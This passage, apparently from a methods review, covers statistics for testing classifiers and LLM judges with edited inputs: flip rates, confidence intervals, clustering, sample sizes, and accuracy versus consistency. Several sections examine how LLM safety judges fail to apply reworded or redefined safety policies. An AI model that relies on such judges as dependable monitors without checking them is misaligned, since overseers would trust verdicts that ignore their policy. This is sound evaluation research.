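| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 50.0% |

The judges clearly respond to leniency, but they are poor at picking out the cases it should affect. Claude changed its verdict almost as often where the human labels agreed as where they differed. Weng and colleagues treat this breakdown as a sanity check, because all four judges changed their verdicts more often on the records where the labels differed. The breakdown isn't conclusive evidence against the judges, because the two policies may be further apart than the two standards the human labellers used, and each figure in the last column rests on only 50 records.

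### A composite score

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4 × E + 0.3 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × U])

E is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, counted as 0 if negative. D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go from "unsafe" to "safe". U is the share of all flips caused by rewording the policy that are "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred under an equivalent rewrite on a record where the human labels agree. The researchers set the weights according to how serious they judged each failure to be, and chose the factor of 5 so that the worst result would be near zero.

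GPT-5.4-mini has the highest score, 0.70. GPT-5.6-sol gets 0.54, which they label "fragile", although it has no excess flips and all its strict-to-lenient flips go the right way. Its entire deduction comes from U, which is 0.31:

1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.54

U, unlike E, isn't corrected for jitter. Three of the five rewrites in the calculation were equivalent, and the human labels agreed on two thirds of the relevant records for this judge. If its flips were pure jitter, spread evenly over rewrites and records, U would be 3/5 × 2/3 = 0.40. The observed U of 0.31 is lower, so it isn't evidence that the policy's wording affected the judge. For GPT-5.4-mini, the labels agreed on only half the records, and pure jitter would give 0.30. Some of its lead may therefore come from the mix of records.

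U is also a share of flips, not of records. If a judge's only flip in response to a rewrite was unreasonable, U would be 1 and the score would be 0, no matter how many verdicts stayed the same.

Another weakness is that the score doesn't include the size of the strict-to-lenient effect. For example, a judge's verdicts might stay the same under every rewrite, and only one might change, from "unsafe" to "safe", when the policy becomes lenient. Then E is 0, D is 1, and U is 0 if we count the absence of flips as zero. This judge gets a perfect score, although it is almost identical to the constant classifier.

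The ranking depends on the policy but little on the weights. Weng and colleagues tried 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini came first among the four smaller judges with nearly all of them. But when they repeated the test with a differently structured policy, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest excess flip rate of the four, at 6.1%, and DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.66. They therefore recommend testing a judge with the policy it will apply and publishing the separate results alongside the score.

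## How many edits a reliable estimate needs

A flip rate comes from a sample of edits, and another sample would have given a slightly different rate. The standard error measures how much the rate typically varies from one sample to the next. For n independent pairs with a flip rate of F, it is

SE = √( F × (1 − F) / n )

With 100 pairs and a flip rate of 0.3, the standard error is √(0.21 / 100) = 0.046. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.21 to 0.39. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many pairs.

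Researchers who test language models often leave such intervals out. A 2020 study by Dallas Card and colleagues found that many standard language datasets were too small to detect the improvements that papers claimed, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a test as an experiment whose questions are a sample from a much larger set.

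### When flips are rare

If none of the n pairs flips, the formula gives a standard error of 0, as if we knew that the classifier never changes its answer. A better approach is to find the highest flip rate that could plausibly have produced no flips. The probability of seeing none is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for F gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 pairs without a flip, we can say with 95% confidence that the true flip rate is below about 3%. To get the bound below 0.3%, we need 1,000 pairs without a flip.

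The textbook interval also does badly when there are only a few flips. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated samples of 20 texts from a classifier that is right 95% of the time. The 95% interval contained the true rate in only 66% of samples. Most of the failures occurred because the classifier got all 20 texts right, which has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) and gives an interval with no width. The same would happen with a flip rate of 5% and 20 pairs. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, did no better in Anglin's simulation, because resampling 20 identical results always gives the same answer.

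The Agresti-Coull interval is a simple repair that adds two imaginary flips and two imaginary non-flips before applying the textbook formula. For example, GLM-4.7-Flash, used as a judge of scientific claims, changed its verdict on two of 96 harmless edits. The textbook interval for its direct effect runs from −0.8% to 4.9%, although a flip rate can't be negative. With the four imaginary results, the rate becomes 4/100 and the interval runs from 0.2% to 7.8%. The related Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.3%. Even if we knew the judge's total effect of 0.168 exactly, the Wilson interval would allow a ratio of total to direct effect anywhere from about 2 to 30.

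Anglin recommends the Agresti-Coull interval as the default for independent texts. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula for large samples.)

### Many edits of the same text

All these intervals assume that the pairs are independent. In Rozanova and colleagues' inference study, 14,270 label-changing context edits came from only 400 starting examples, or seeds. If a classifier has trouble with a seed's word pair, it may fail on most of that seed's edits, so the thirtieth failure adds little to what we learned from the first.

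The within-seed correlation ρ measures how similar the results are within a seed. It is 0 if the seed makes no difference and 1 if all edits of a seed give the same result. With an average of B edits per seed, clustering multiplies the variance of the flip rate by approximately

design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

and the standard error by the square root of this. Here B is 14,270 / 400 = 35.7. At a flip rate of 0.3, the results are:

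| Within-seed correlation | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14,270 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 3,200 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 11.4 | 1,250 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 400 | 0.023 |

Rozanova and colleagues don't report the correlation, but other tests give a rough idea of it. Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the naive one on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has each maths question in ten languages. On RACE-H, with three or four questions per passage, it was 1.10 times as large. Through the design effect, these ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. They measure correlation in whether answers are correct, not in whether predictions flip, but they suggest that 0.3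 is a reasonable guess.

A study's budget should therefore go to new source texts before additional edits of the same ones. With m seeds and n pairs in total, the squared standard error is

SE² = F × (1 − F) × [ ρ/m + (1 − ρ)/n ]

More edits per seed reduce only the second term. With 400 seeds, a flip rate of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.0139 with ten edits per seed and 0.0130 with 36. An unlimited number would lower it only to 0.0125. Anglin gives a similar example for a classifier with 90% accuracy, a correlation of 0.1 and 400 labelled texts. The 95% interval is ±4.3 percentage points if each author wrote ten of the texts and ±9.3 points if each wrote 50.

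The 400 seeds aren't fully independent either. Rozanova and colleagues edited many different seeds into the same contexts, and several seeds may share a word pair. Suppose the edits used 100 different contexts, and whether the prediction flipped depended only on the new context. The sample would then contain only 100 independent results, with a standard error of 0.046. Resampling only the seeds wouldn't reveal this larger error, because every resample would contain nearly the same contexts, so the tester would have to resample the contexts too.

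Seeds with unrelated terms also contribute nothing to the total effect, because no context edit can change their label. They make up about 19% of the test set. If the 400 seeds have the same mix, the 14,270 pairs come from about 324 of them.

### What the inference results can support

Rozanova and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but we can check which of their results would still hold after accounting for clustering. The next table shows the difference between the total and direct effects of word-pair edits for three models, with its standard error under three assumptions. We calculated the standard errors as if the two sets of edits were independent of each other. HELP is a training set designed to improve this kind of inference.

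| Model | Gap | SE, no correlation | SE, correlation 0.3 | SE, correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on SNLI | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| The same model after training on HELP | 0.029 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| roberta-large-mnli | 0.269 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.034 |

If all the pairs were independent, BERT's gap of 0.009 would be just over two standard errors from zero, which would normally count as significant. A within-seed correlation of only 0.01 is enough to bring it within two standard errors. After training on HELP, BERT's gap is larger but still within two standard errors of zero at a correlation of 0.3. The gap for roberta-large-mnli is nearly eight standard errors from zero even in the worst case, so it is real unless the overlap between seeds is severe. Training this model on HELP increased the gap to 0.478, and the choice of 400 seeds can't explain an increase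 that large.

Rozanova and colleagues' "margin of error" may also explain why roberta-large-mnli's total effect for context edits was below its direct effect. Both effects were low, so suppose they were about 0.1. The 95% margin for their difference is then ±0.6 percentage points if the pairs are independent, ±2.3 points at a correlation of 0.3, and ±4.2 points at full correlation. Chance could therefore explain a shortfall of a point or two, but only because the pairs are clustered, and it would be a poor explanation for ten points. If the shortfall is small, the result gives no evidence that the model responds to monotonicity beyond its response to wording. Nor does it prove that the two effects are equal, since the true total effect could be a few points higher than the direct one.

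In the 2023 version of the paper, Rozanova and colleagues describe their figures as "sample-specific estimates" that larger samples might improve. More edits of the same 400 seeds would hardly improve the estimates.

### Sample size for an excess flip rate

To choose a sample size, the tester first decides how small an effect the test should detect and how often. The probability of detecting an effect of a given size is the test's power, and 80% is a common target. For an excess flip rate, each item has a result dᵢ under the targeted edit and a result cᵢ under the control, both 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. The excess is the average of dᵢ − cᵢ. To detect an excess of δ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, we need about

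n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d − c) / δ²

items, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The variance is

Var(d − c) = Var(d) + Var(c) − 2 × Cov(d, c)

Weng and colleagues, who tested safety judges with reworded policies, used a different formula:

n = (1.96 × σ₀ + 0.84 × σ₁)² / δ²

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single flip at the baseline rate and at the baseline rate plus δ. For a baseline of 5% and an excess δ of 5 percentage points, these are 0.218 and 0.300, and the formula gives 185 items. For an excess of 3 points, it gives 477. But this formula is for comparing one measured rate with a fixed number, so it assumes the baseline is known to be exactly 5%, when the tester has to estimate that too.

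If the tester measures each rate once per item and the results are independent, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.1375. The required number is then 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.05², or about 431. Positive correlation lowers it, because items that flip under both edits cancel out:

| Assumption about the baseline | Items for 5 points | Items for 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 185 | 477 |
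| Measured once per item, independent | 431 | 1,055 |
| Measured once per item, correlation 0.5 | 226 | 540 |
| Measured once per item, highest possible correlation | 149 | 253 |

Weng and colleagues call their formula conservative because ignoring the positive correlation raises the number of items it requires. The formula also ignores the uncertainty in the baseline, which lowers that number. The two effects cancel out at a correlation of about 0.6, so 185 items are too few if the correlation is lower.

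The paper averages the disagreements among three runs of each original prompt, which makes the baseline somewhat more precise than a single comparison would. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, 500 items and a change of syntax, it reports an interval of about ±2.75 points. The interval would be ±2.4 points if the baseline were known exactly and ±3.0 if it were estimated independently, so the correlation offset only part of the baseline's uncertainty.

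The p-values in Yang and colleagues' test of medical exam questions imply correlations of about 0.4 for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger one, since some questions flip easily under any edit. Detecting small effects still takes very large samples. If the smaller model's true excess under the gender swap is the 0.8 points they measured, detecting it with 80% power would take about 20,000 questions instead of 919.

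A larger sample doesn't correct a baseline that measures the wrong thing. On one of Weng and colleagues' two benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate was −2.9%, with an interval from −5.0% to −0.7%, which would mean that the judge was more consistent when the policy was reworded than when it was the same. They attribute this to higher jitter on that benchmark, but higher jitter should raise the flip rate both with and without rewording. A more likely cause is that they seem to compare each reworded run with the majority verdict of three original runs, but measure jitter between single runs. Suppose a judge answers "unsafe" 10% of the time on some record, whatever the wording. Two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with the majority of three only 12% of the time. The excess is then −6 points although the wording has no effect, and a larger sample would only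 narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Pairing and resampling

The covariance term above comes from applying both edits to the same items. A tester who used different texts for the control would lose this advantage. The same holds for comparing two models. Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question before calculating the standard error. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula in the paper gives a half.)

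For a measure with one value per text, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, Yang and colleagues use a paired t-test to check whether the average divergence is higher under the targeted edit than under the paraphrase. They use a bootstrap for mutual information and the phi coefficient, which have no value for a single text, and also for the flip rate. They draw 100 texts with replacement from the original 100, calculate the measure for both edits on that draw, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value for the flip rate is the share of draws in which the targeted edit causes no more flips than the paraphrase.

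When each text has several edits, the tester should use the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole texts and keeps each text's edits together. Weng and colleagues use it with 10,000 draws, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses it for paraphrases of the same question. That paper cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors from typical language model tests are 40 to 60% too small.

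The cluster bootstrap can still give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. Anglin simulated a classifier with an average accuracy of 90% that did better on some authors than on others, with a within-author correlation of about 0.1. The samples had between 5 and 50 authors. With about 30 texts per author, the Agresti-Coull interval without any adjustment contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. These are the results for 20 authors with about 30 texts each:

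| Method | How often the 95% interval contained the true value |
|---|---|
| Agresti-Coull, adjusted for the design effect | 93.0% |
| The same, also adjusted for the small number of authors | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 94.7% |

The hierarchical bootstrap resamples authors, then texts within each author. Both bootstraps in the table include an imaginary author with one correct and one incorrect classification, for the same reason as the imaginary flips above. With only about three texts per author, the cluster bootstrap was accurate enough, and the hierarchical one gave wider intervals than necessary. In a test with edits, the source text takes the place of the author, so the same problem would arise in a study with 20 templates and 30 variants of each.

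Jitter adds another source of variation, which the tester can reduce by running each text several times and averaging. Miller works through a case in which questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Two answers per question lower the variance of the average score by a third, four lower it by half, and no number of answers can lower it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. For example, a 60% chance of a correct answer can become 100%, and a 40% chance can become zero.

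### Choosing a measure with enough power

With small samples, a measure based on probabilities may detect an effect that the flip rate misses. Yang and colleagues simulated this with the two Llama models and three questions from their medical experiment. They took the models' real log-odds of "yes" for the 100 texts and added random noise to represent a paraphrase. For the targeted edit, they added noise of the same size plus a further random shift. They varied the size of the shift and ran 1,000 simulations for each setting to see how often each measure detected it.

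On the question about visiting a clinic, with the smaller model and moderate noise, the two divergences detected the shift almost every time once it was large enough. The flip rate, mutual information and phi detected it only about 5% of the time, which is the false positive rate expected at this significance level when there is no effect. On the question about medical resources, where the model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 texts, mutual information and phi never detected a shift. When there was no shift, the tests gave false positives 4.3% of the time on average, so the divergences' higher detection rate wasn't due to excess false positives.

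The simulation probably exaggerates the gap for some classifiers. Yang and colleagues calculated the divergences from exact probabilities, but for the flip rate they drew each answer at random according to its probability. The sampling added noise only to the flip rate. A classifier that always outputs its most probable label doesn't have this noise, so its flip rate should be more powerful than the simulation suggests.

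Their data on biographies of professors and nurses show a milder version of the same pattern. With 4,472 biographies, the gender swap had a significant effect on Qwen3-8B by every measure, including an excess flip rate of 0.6 points. With a separate set of 1,724, the excess was 0.3 points and not significant (p = 0.09), but the effect measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence still was (p of about 0.00002). The excess lost significance partly because the sample was smaller and partly because the estimate was half as large. For Qwen3-32B, the flip rate remained significant in the smaller set.

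### The cost of many tests

Studies of this kind usually test several edits, questions, models and measures. If none of the edits had an effect, 120 tests at the 5% level would still produce six significant results on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues' threshold of 0.004 is 0.05 divided by the twelve tests in each group. Across all 120 tests, this threshold reduces the expected number of false positives to 0.5.

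The stricter significance level for twelve tests changes 1.96 in the sample-size formula to 2.87. This raises the required number of items by 75%, from 431 to about 755 for a 5-point excess. Correcting for all 120 tests together would raise the number to about 1,050.

With a fixed sample, the correction instead increases the smallest effect that the test can reliably detect. With 100 texts, a baseline flip rate of 5% and independent results, the smallest detectable excess is about 12 points for a single test and about 17 points after correcting for twelve. The only significant flip-rate result in Yang and colleagues' 120 tests was an excess of 17 points, for colourful language. Their one-sided tests and the correlation between edits lower these limits somewhat, but the study could easily have missed a gender effect of five points. Some suggestive results were also not significant after the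 correction. With the larger model, for example, adding hedges raised the KL divergence on the question about managing at home with a p-value of 0.016, which would have been significant as a single test.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of edits needed, but a tester can avoid much of this increase by choosing one main measure and a few main comparisons before seeing the results. The correction counts five measures of the same outputs as five separate tests, even though they don't provide five independent pieces of evidence.

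### What more pairs cannot fix

Filling a template with new numbers can produce any number of pairs, but it doesn't add templates. Stolfo and colleagues' 218,500 arithmetic pairs came from only 437 templates. If those pairs were independent, the standard error at a flip rate of 0.3 would be 0.001. With a within-template correlation of 0.3, it is 0.0120. Using 20 pairs per template instead of 500, as they did for the largest models, raises it only to 0.0127. They could have used 20 for every model with almost no loss of precision.

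The larger standard error applies if we want to know how the model would do on other templates of the same kind. If we care only about these 437, the choice of templates adds no uncertainty and the smaller standard error is about right. Most papers draw conclusions about arithmetic or inference in general, so they need the larger one. Even the larger one assumes the templates are a random sample of such problems, but researchers usually take whatever existing datasets contain.

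The same limit applies to wording. Yang and colleagues' added-sentence control used the same sentence for every patient. More patients would give a more precise estimate of that sentence's effect, but testing whether the effect is typical of harmless additions would require other sentences. Rozanova and colleagues' edits vary two features, monotonicity and the relation between two terms. More such pairs would not show how the models handle dates or quantities.

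A conventional confidence interval is almost useless with very few wordings. Weng and colleagues measured GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate under two base policies and got 1.1% and 6.1%. The average is 3.6%, and its standard error is 2.5 points if we treat the policies as a random sample of two. With two observations, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors on either side, instead of the 1.96 used for large samples, so it runs from about −28% to 35%. Testing more agent records under the same two policies would barely narrow it.

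## What accuracy shows and what it misses

Accuracy and flip rates both come from a classifier's predictions, so each limits the other. Suppose a task has two labels, and we run the classifier on both texts of every edited pair. There are four possible results:

| Original text | Edited text | Prediction if the edit changes the label | Prediction if the edit preserves the label |
|---|---|---|---|
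| Right | Right | Changes | Stays the same |
| Right | Wrong | Stays the same | Changes |
| Wrong | Right | Stays the same | Changes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Changes | Stays the same |

Let *b* be the share of label-changing pairs on which the classifier is right both times, and *w* the share on which it is wrong both times. Let A be its accuracy on these pairs, counting both texts. Every other pair has exactly one right answer, so

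TCE = *b* + *w*

A = *b* + ½ × (1 − *b* − *w*)

The second equation simplifies to *b* − *w* = 2A − 1. Combining it with the first gives

*b* = (TCE + 2A − 1) / 2

*w* = (TCE − 2A + 1) / 2

Neither share can be negative, so the total effect is at least |2A − 1|.

For label-preserving pairs, let A be the accuracy on those pairs instead. The prediction changes when exactly one of the two answers is right. Each flip therefore needs one right answer and one wrong one, and there are on average 2A right answers and 2(1 − A) wrong ones per pair. This gives

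DCE ≤ 2 × min(A, 1 − A)

With more than two labels, a classifier can be wrong about both texts in different ways. It can answer "neutral" both times when the correct label goes from entailment to contradiction, or give two different wrong answers when the correct label stays the same. High accuracy still guarantees good scores, but low accuracy no longer tells us anything about the flip rates:

| Accuracy on the pairs | Lowest TCE, two labels | Highest DCE, two labels | Lowest TCE, three or more | Highest DCE, three or more |
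|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |

A classifier that is 95% accurate on the edited pairs can't do badly on either flip rate, so a classifier with excellent benchmark accuracy but a poor total effect must be less accurate on the edited pairs than on the benchmark. This can easily happen because benchmarks contain few texts whose label depends on the edited feature.

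### Eight inference models

Rozanova and colleagues compared the flip rates of their eight models with accuracy on standard inference datasets. The models are small and old by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment" for every dataset because HELP, the training set for monotonicity reasoning, has only two labels. They describe sensitivity to context edits with words ranging from "lowest" to "highest". The fifth column, (1 + TCE) / 2, is the highest accuracy on label-changing word-pair edits that is possible given a model's total causal effect (TCE).

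| Model | SNLI accuracy | MNLI accuracy | Word-pair TCE | Highest possible accuracy on those pairs | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SNLI | 0.766 | 0.620 | 0.350 | 0.68 | Mid |
| The same, then HELP | 0.757 | 0.627 | 0.361 | 0.68 | Mid |
| BART, trained on MNLI | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.618 | 0.81 | Low |
| The same, then HELP | 0.727 | 0.802 | 0.766 | 0.88 | Highest |
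| RoBERTa, trained on MNLI | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.613 | 0.81 | Lowest |
| The same, then HELP | 0.738 | 0.668 | 0.754 | 0.88 | Highest |
| RoBERTa, trained on four collections | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.84 | Lowest |
| InfoBERT | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.674 | 0.84 | Low |

RoBERTa trained on MNLI (roberta-large-mnli) classifies 94% of MNLI correctly, but at most 81% of the texts in the label-changing word-pair edits. Its direct effect of 0.343 similarly limits its accuracy on the label-preserving edits to 1 − 0.343/2, or 83%. Its actual accuracy on either set of edits could be much lower.

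The gap is larger for the context edits. The four models with at least 93% accuracy on both benchmarks have the lowest sensitivity to context. If a classifier rarely changes its answer between the two texts in a label-changing pair, it is right about half the time on such pairs, because the same answer is correct for one text and wrong for the other. For example, if RoBERTa's total effect were 0.1, its accuracy on these pairs would be between 0.45 and 0.55.

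A model can be this bad at contexts and still do well on MNLI. RoBERTa gets 5.9% of MNLI wrong. If it is right half the time on examples whose label depends on whether the context is upward or downward monotone, those examples make up at most 11.8% of the dataset, even if they account for all its errors. Yet a third of MNLI hypotheses contain an expression that isn't upward monotone. Such expressions include superlatives and the "if" part of conditionals, and Choi quotes the linguist Bill MacCartney's remark that they are "surprisingly widespread". Presumably the label in many of these examples depends on something else in the sentence.

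Among the models not trained on HELP, BERT is the weakest on both the benchmarks and the word-pair edits. But its results may be unreliable. It scores 62% on MNLI, while a program that always answered "non-entailment" would score about 65%, because only about a third of the examples are entailments. Inference models number their labels differently, and in the 2023 version of the paper, Rozanova and colleagues warn that they may have mixed some up despite their checks. For a model with three labels, reading "neutral" as "entailment" would distort both the accuracy and the flip rates.

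### What training on HELP changed

After training on HELP, RoBERTa's word-pair total effect rose from 0.613 to 0.754 and its direct effect fell from 0.343 to 0.276. Its sensitivity to context went from the lowest of the eight models to the highest, while its robustness to context edits fell only from "highest" to "high". The RoBERTa model trained on four collections had much more training data than the one trained on MNLI alone but was just as insensitive to context, so adding ordinary inference data doesn't seem to help.

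The improvement on word pairs was a surprise because researchers had assumed that HELP improved only the treatment of contexts. They based this on earlier work that used probing, which trains a small classifier to predict a feature from a model's internal representation. In that work, the relation between the two terms became slightly harder to detect in RoBERTa after training on HELP.

But RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 0.941 to 0.668, about what it would get by always answering "non-entailment". Rozanova and colleagues suggest that any training that discourages shortcuts may lower benchmark scores, because models use those shortcuts to get some of their right answers. On this reading, the model got better at inference even though its score fell.

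The other possibility is that the model gained one skill and lost another. Neural networks often lose abilities when they are trained further on a narrow dataset like HELP. This seems the better explanation for most of the drop, because a model that had stopped using shortcuts and could still judge ordinary inferences would get most of MNLI right without them, as people do. A model that can't do this hasn't become better at inference in general.

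The results on ANLI also favour this explanation. People wrote ANLI's examples to fool existing models, so shortcuts should be less useful on it. If HELP mainly removed shortcuts, accuracy on ANLI should stay the same or improve. BART's accuracy fell by 6 to 7 percentage points on all three parts of ANLI. RoBERTa's fell by 5 points on the first part and rose by 2.5 and 4 points on the other two.

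Models that improve by similar amounts on the edits can lose different amounts of accuracy. The word-pair total effect rose by about the same amount for BART and RoBERTa, but MNLI accuracy fell by 14 points for BART and 27 for RoBERTa. On SNLI, however, the two models lost about the same amount. Training on a mixture of HELP and MNLI would be a fairer test of whether a model can do well on both the edits and MNLI. Measuring accuracy on the edited pairs would also show how many of the additional flips led to right answers.

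### Counting the pairs that are entirely right

Contrast-set consistency, which Gardner and colleagues proposed along with contrast sets, combines accuracy with the response to an edit. It is the share of sets in which the model gets every text right, including the original. For pairs with a two-way label that changes, it is simply *b*. We can therefore calculate the flip rate from consistency and accuracy:

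TCE = 2*b* − 2A + 1

One of their tests checked whether a program could tell which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks", because the commanders are the people to talk with. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded". The program correctly analysed 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones, an average of 55.4%. Its consistency was 17.3%. With only two plausible answers, the formula gives a total effect of about 0.24, half that of a coin flip. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the program mostly relies on which of the two words goes better with "with" and ignores the rest of the phrase. Its score of 95.7% on a standard test of sentence analysis did not reveal this.

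The film reviews give a more favourable picture. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the 488 reviews that Gardner and colleagues had edited. From the percentages they report, we can reconstruct all four counts:

| | Edited review right | Edited review wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 398 | 72 |
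| Original wrong | 16 | 2 |

The classifier changed its answer on 400 of the 488 pairs. If every edit reversed the sentiment as intended, that is a total effect of 0.82, and the classifier was right both before and after the edit in all but two of those 400 pairs. The main problem is the 72 reviews where it was right before the edit but kept the same answer after the sentiment reversed.

Edited texts could also be harder to read. To check this, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on edits that others in the group had made. Their accuracy was only 0.4 points lower on edited film reviews than on the originals, while BERT's was 9.6 points lower. On a dataset about which person a passage refers to, their own accuracy fell by 6.8 points, so difficulty may explain part of the model's 15-point drop there.

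Consistency is hard to compare between models with different accuracies, because a more accurate model will usually get more pairs entirely right. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, therefore calculate which values are possible. If a model gives *a* right answers on *n* pairs, it must have at least *a* − *n* pairs entirely right (or zero, if that is negative) and can have at most *a*/2. They then imagine distributing the *a* right answers at random over the 2*n* texts. The number of ways to get exactly *c* pairs entirely right is

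C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*)

where C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* items from *n*. The first factor chooses the pairs that are entirely right, the second chooses the pairs with one right answer, and the third chooses which of their two texts is the right one. Relative consistency is the share of all arrangements with no more pairs entirely right than the model has.

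They compare two invented models on 100 pairs. We can add the flip rates that these models would have if the pairs had a two-way label that changed:

| | Accuracy | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Relative consistency | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 65% | 45 | 40 | 15 | 93.0% | 0.60 |
| Second model | 75% | 55 | 40 | 5 | 37.1% | 0.60 |

The second model is better for practical use, as Johnson and Marasović say, but its total effect is the same and its relative consistency is much lower. The formula *b* − *w* = 2A − 1 explains why. At a given accuracy, each additional pair that is entirely right means another that is entirely wrong. Relative consistency is therefore higher when a model makes its mistakes in the same pairs. Johnson and Marasović propose it for studying whether a training method makes a model treat related texts alike, and it is useful for that, but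 it doesn't measure overall quality. Their calculation also assumes that all texts are equally difficult, which they acknowledge is false.

With two labels, consistency and accuracy together contain all the information in the total effect, and they also show how often the flips were correct. With more labels, the flip rate adds information, because consistency doesn't show whether the edit changed the model's prediction when the model is wrong about one or both texts.

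### Whether the rankings agree

Judging by the algebra, accuracy and flip rates should agree when the benchmark and the edits test similar things. Stolfo and colleagues found modest agreement when they tested models on arithmetic problems. They counted an answer as accurate if it was among the model's ten most probable, and compared this accuracy with the effects on confidence (RCC) for each template. Accuracy correlated at 0.24 with the total effect of the numbers and at 0.49 with that of the template. Its correlations with the corresponding direct effects were −0.26 and −0.36. They see this as support for their framework, but even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Some agreement was also inevitable, because the RCC is calculated from the probability of the correct answer.

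More recent studies have found closer agreement between accuracy and stability under label-preserving edits, at least among larger models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased benchmark questions and measured how often each model kept its answer. The correlation between this rate and accuracy was 0.79 for models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, but −0.51 for smaller models. The limit on the direct effect predicts the positive correlation, because a model that is nearly always right has few opportunities to change its answer. A weak model has no such limit when there are several options, but it can still be very stable if it keeps choosing the same wrong one.

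*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small open-weight models on medical questions. Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers when the prompt was reworded, but had the lowest accuracy, between 33.0% and 43.5% depending on the dataset.

The rankings agree less for label-changing edits. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, as judges of whether prompts were safe. They varied the definition of "unsafe". One new definition allowed any mention of self-harm and prohibited any mention of sexual content. Another prohibited even neutral information about sensitive topics. On prompts in four languages, the new definitions changed the correct verdict in over 15% of cases, but the judges' verdicts changed in only 5% on average. Even if all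 of those changes were on prompts whose correct verdict had changed, the average total effect was at most a third.

Accuracy alone would not have shown whether the judges used the definition in their prompt. They were about as accurate with the standard definition as with none, so a judge could ignore the definition and still get a good score. Alloula and colleagues found no significant correlation between a judge's accuracy and how often it changed its verdicts under a new definition. With only 13 judges, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so a moderate relationship could still exist.

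The judges could follow unfamiliar definitions. Most made no mistakes when the definition said that only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models got 15 to 45% of cases wrong when the prompts were dangerous in the usual sense. When the categories were called 1 and 2 instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many answers in response to the new definitions, so the problem seems to be that training has given them a fixed idea of what "unsafe" means. Weng and colleagues also report that safety judges can have similar accuracy but respond very differently to edited policies, though the composite score behind that claim has problems.

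High accuracy on edited inputs can be a bad sign if the edit should have changed the answer. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, edited programming problems and ran six models' solutions against the original tests. With 90% of the problem description missing, the solutions still passed in 85% of cases. The models may have recognised well-known problems and reproduced solutions they had seen in training. Accuracy on the original problems doesn't show whether a model did this or solved the problem as written.

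### What accuracy measures better

The drop in RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy after training on HELP is also a reason to keep the benchmark. The word-pair and context edits showed a clear improvement, and a developer who relied on them alone would not have seen that the model had lost much of its ability to judge ordinary inferences. A broad benchmark can reveal such losses because it includes difficulties beyond the features that testers thought to edit.

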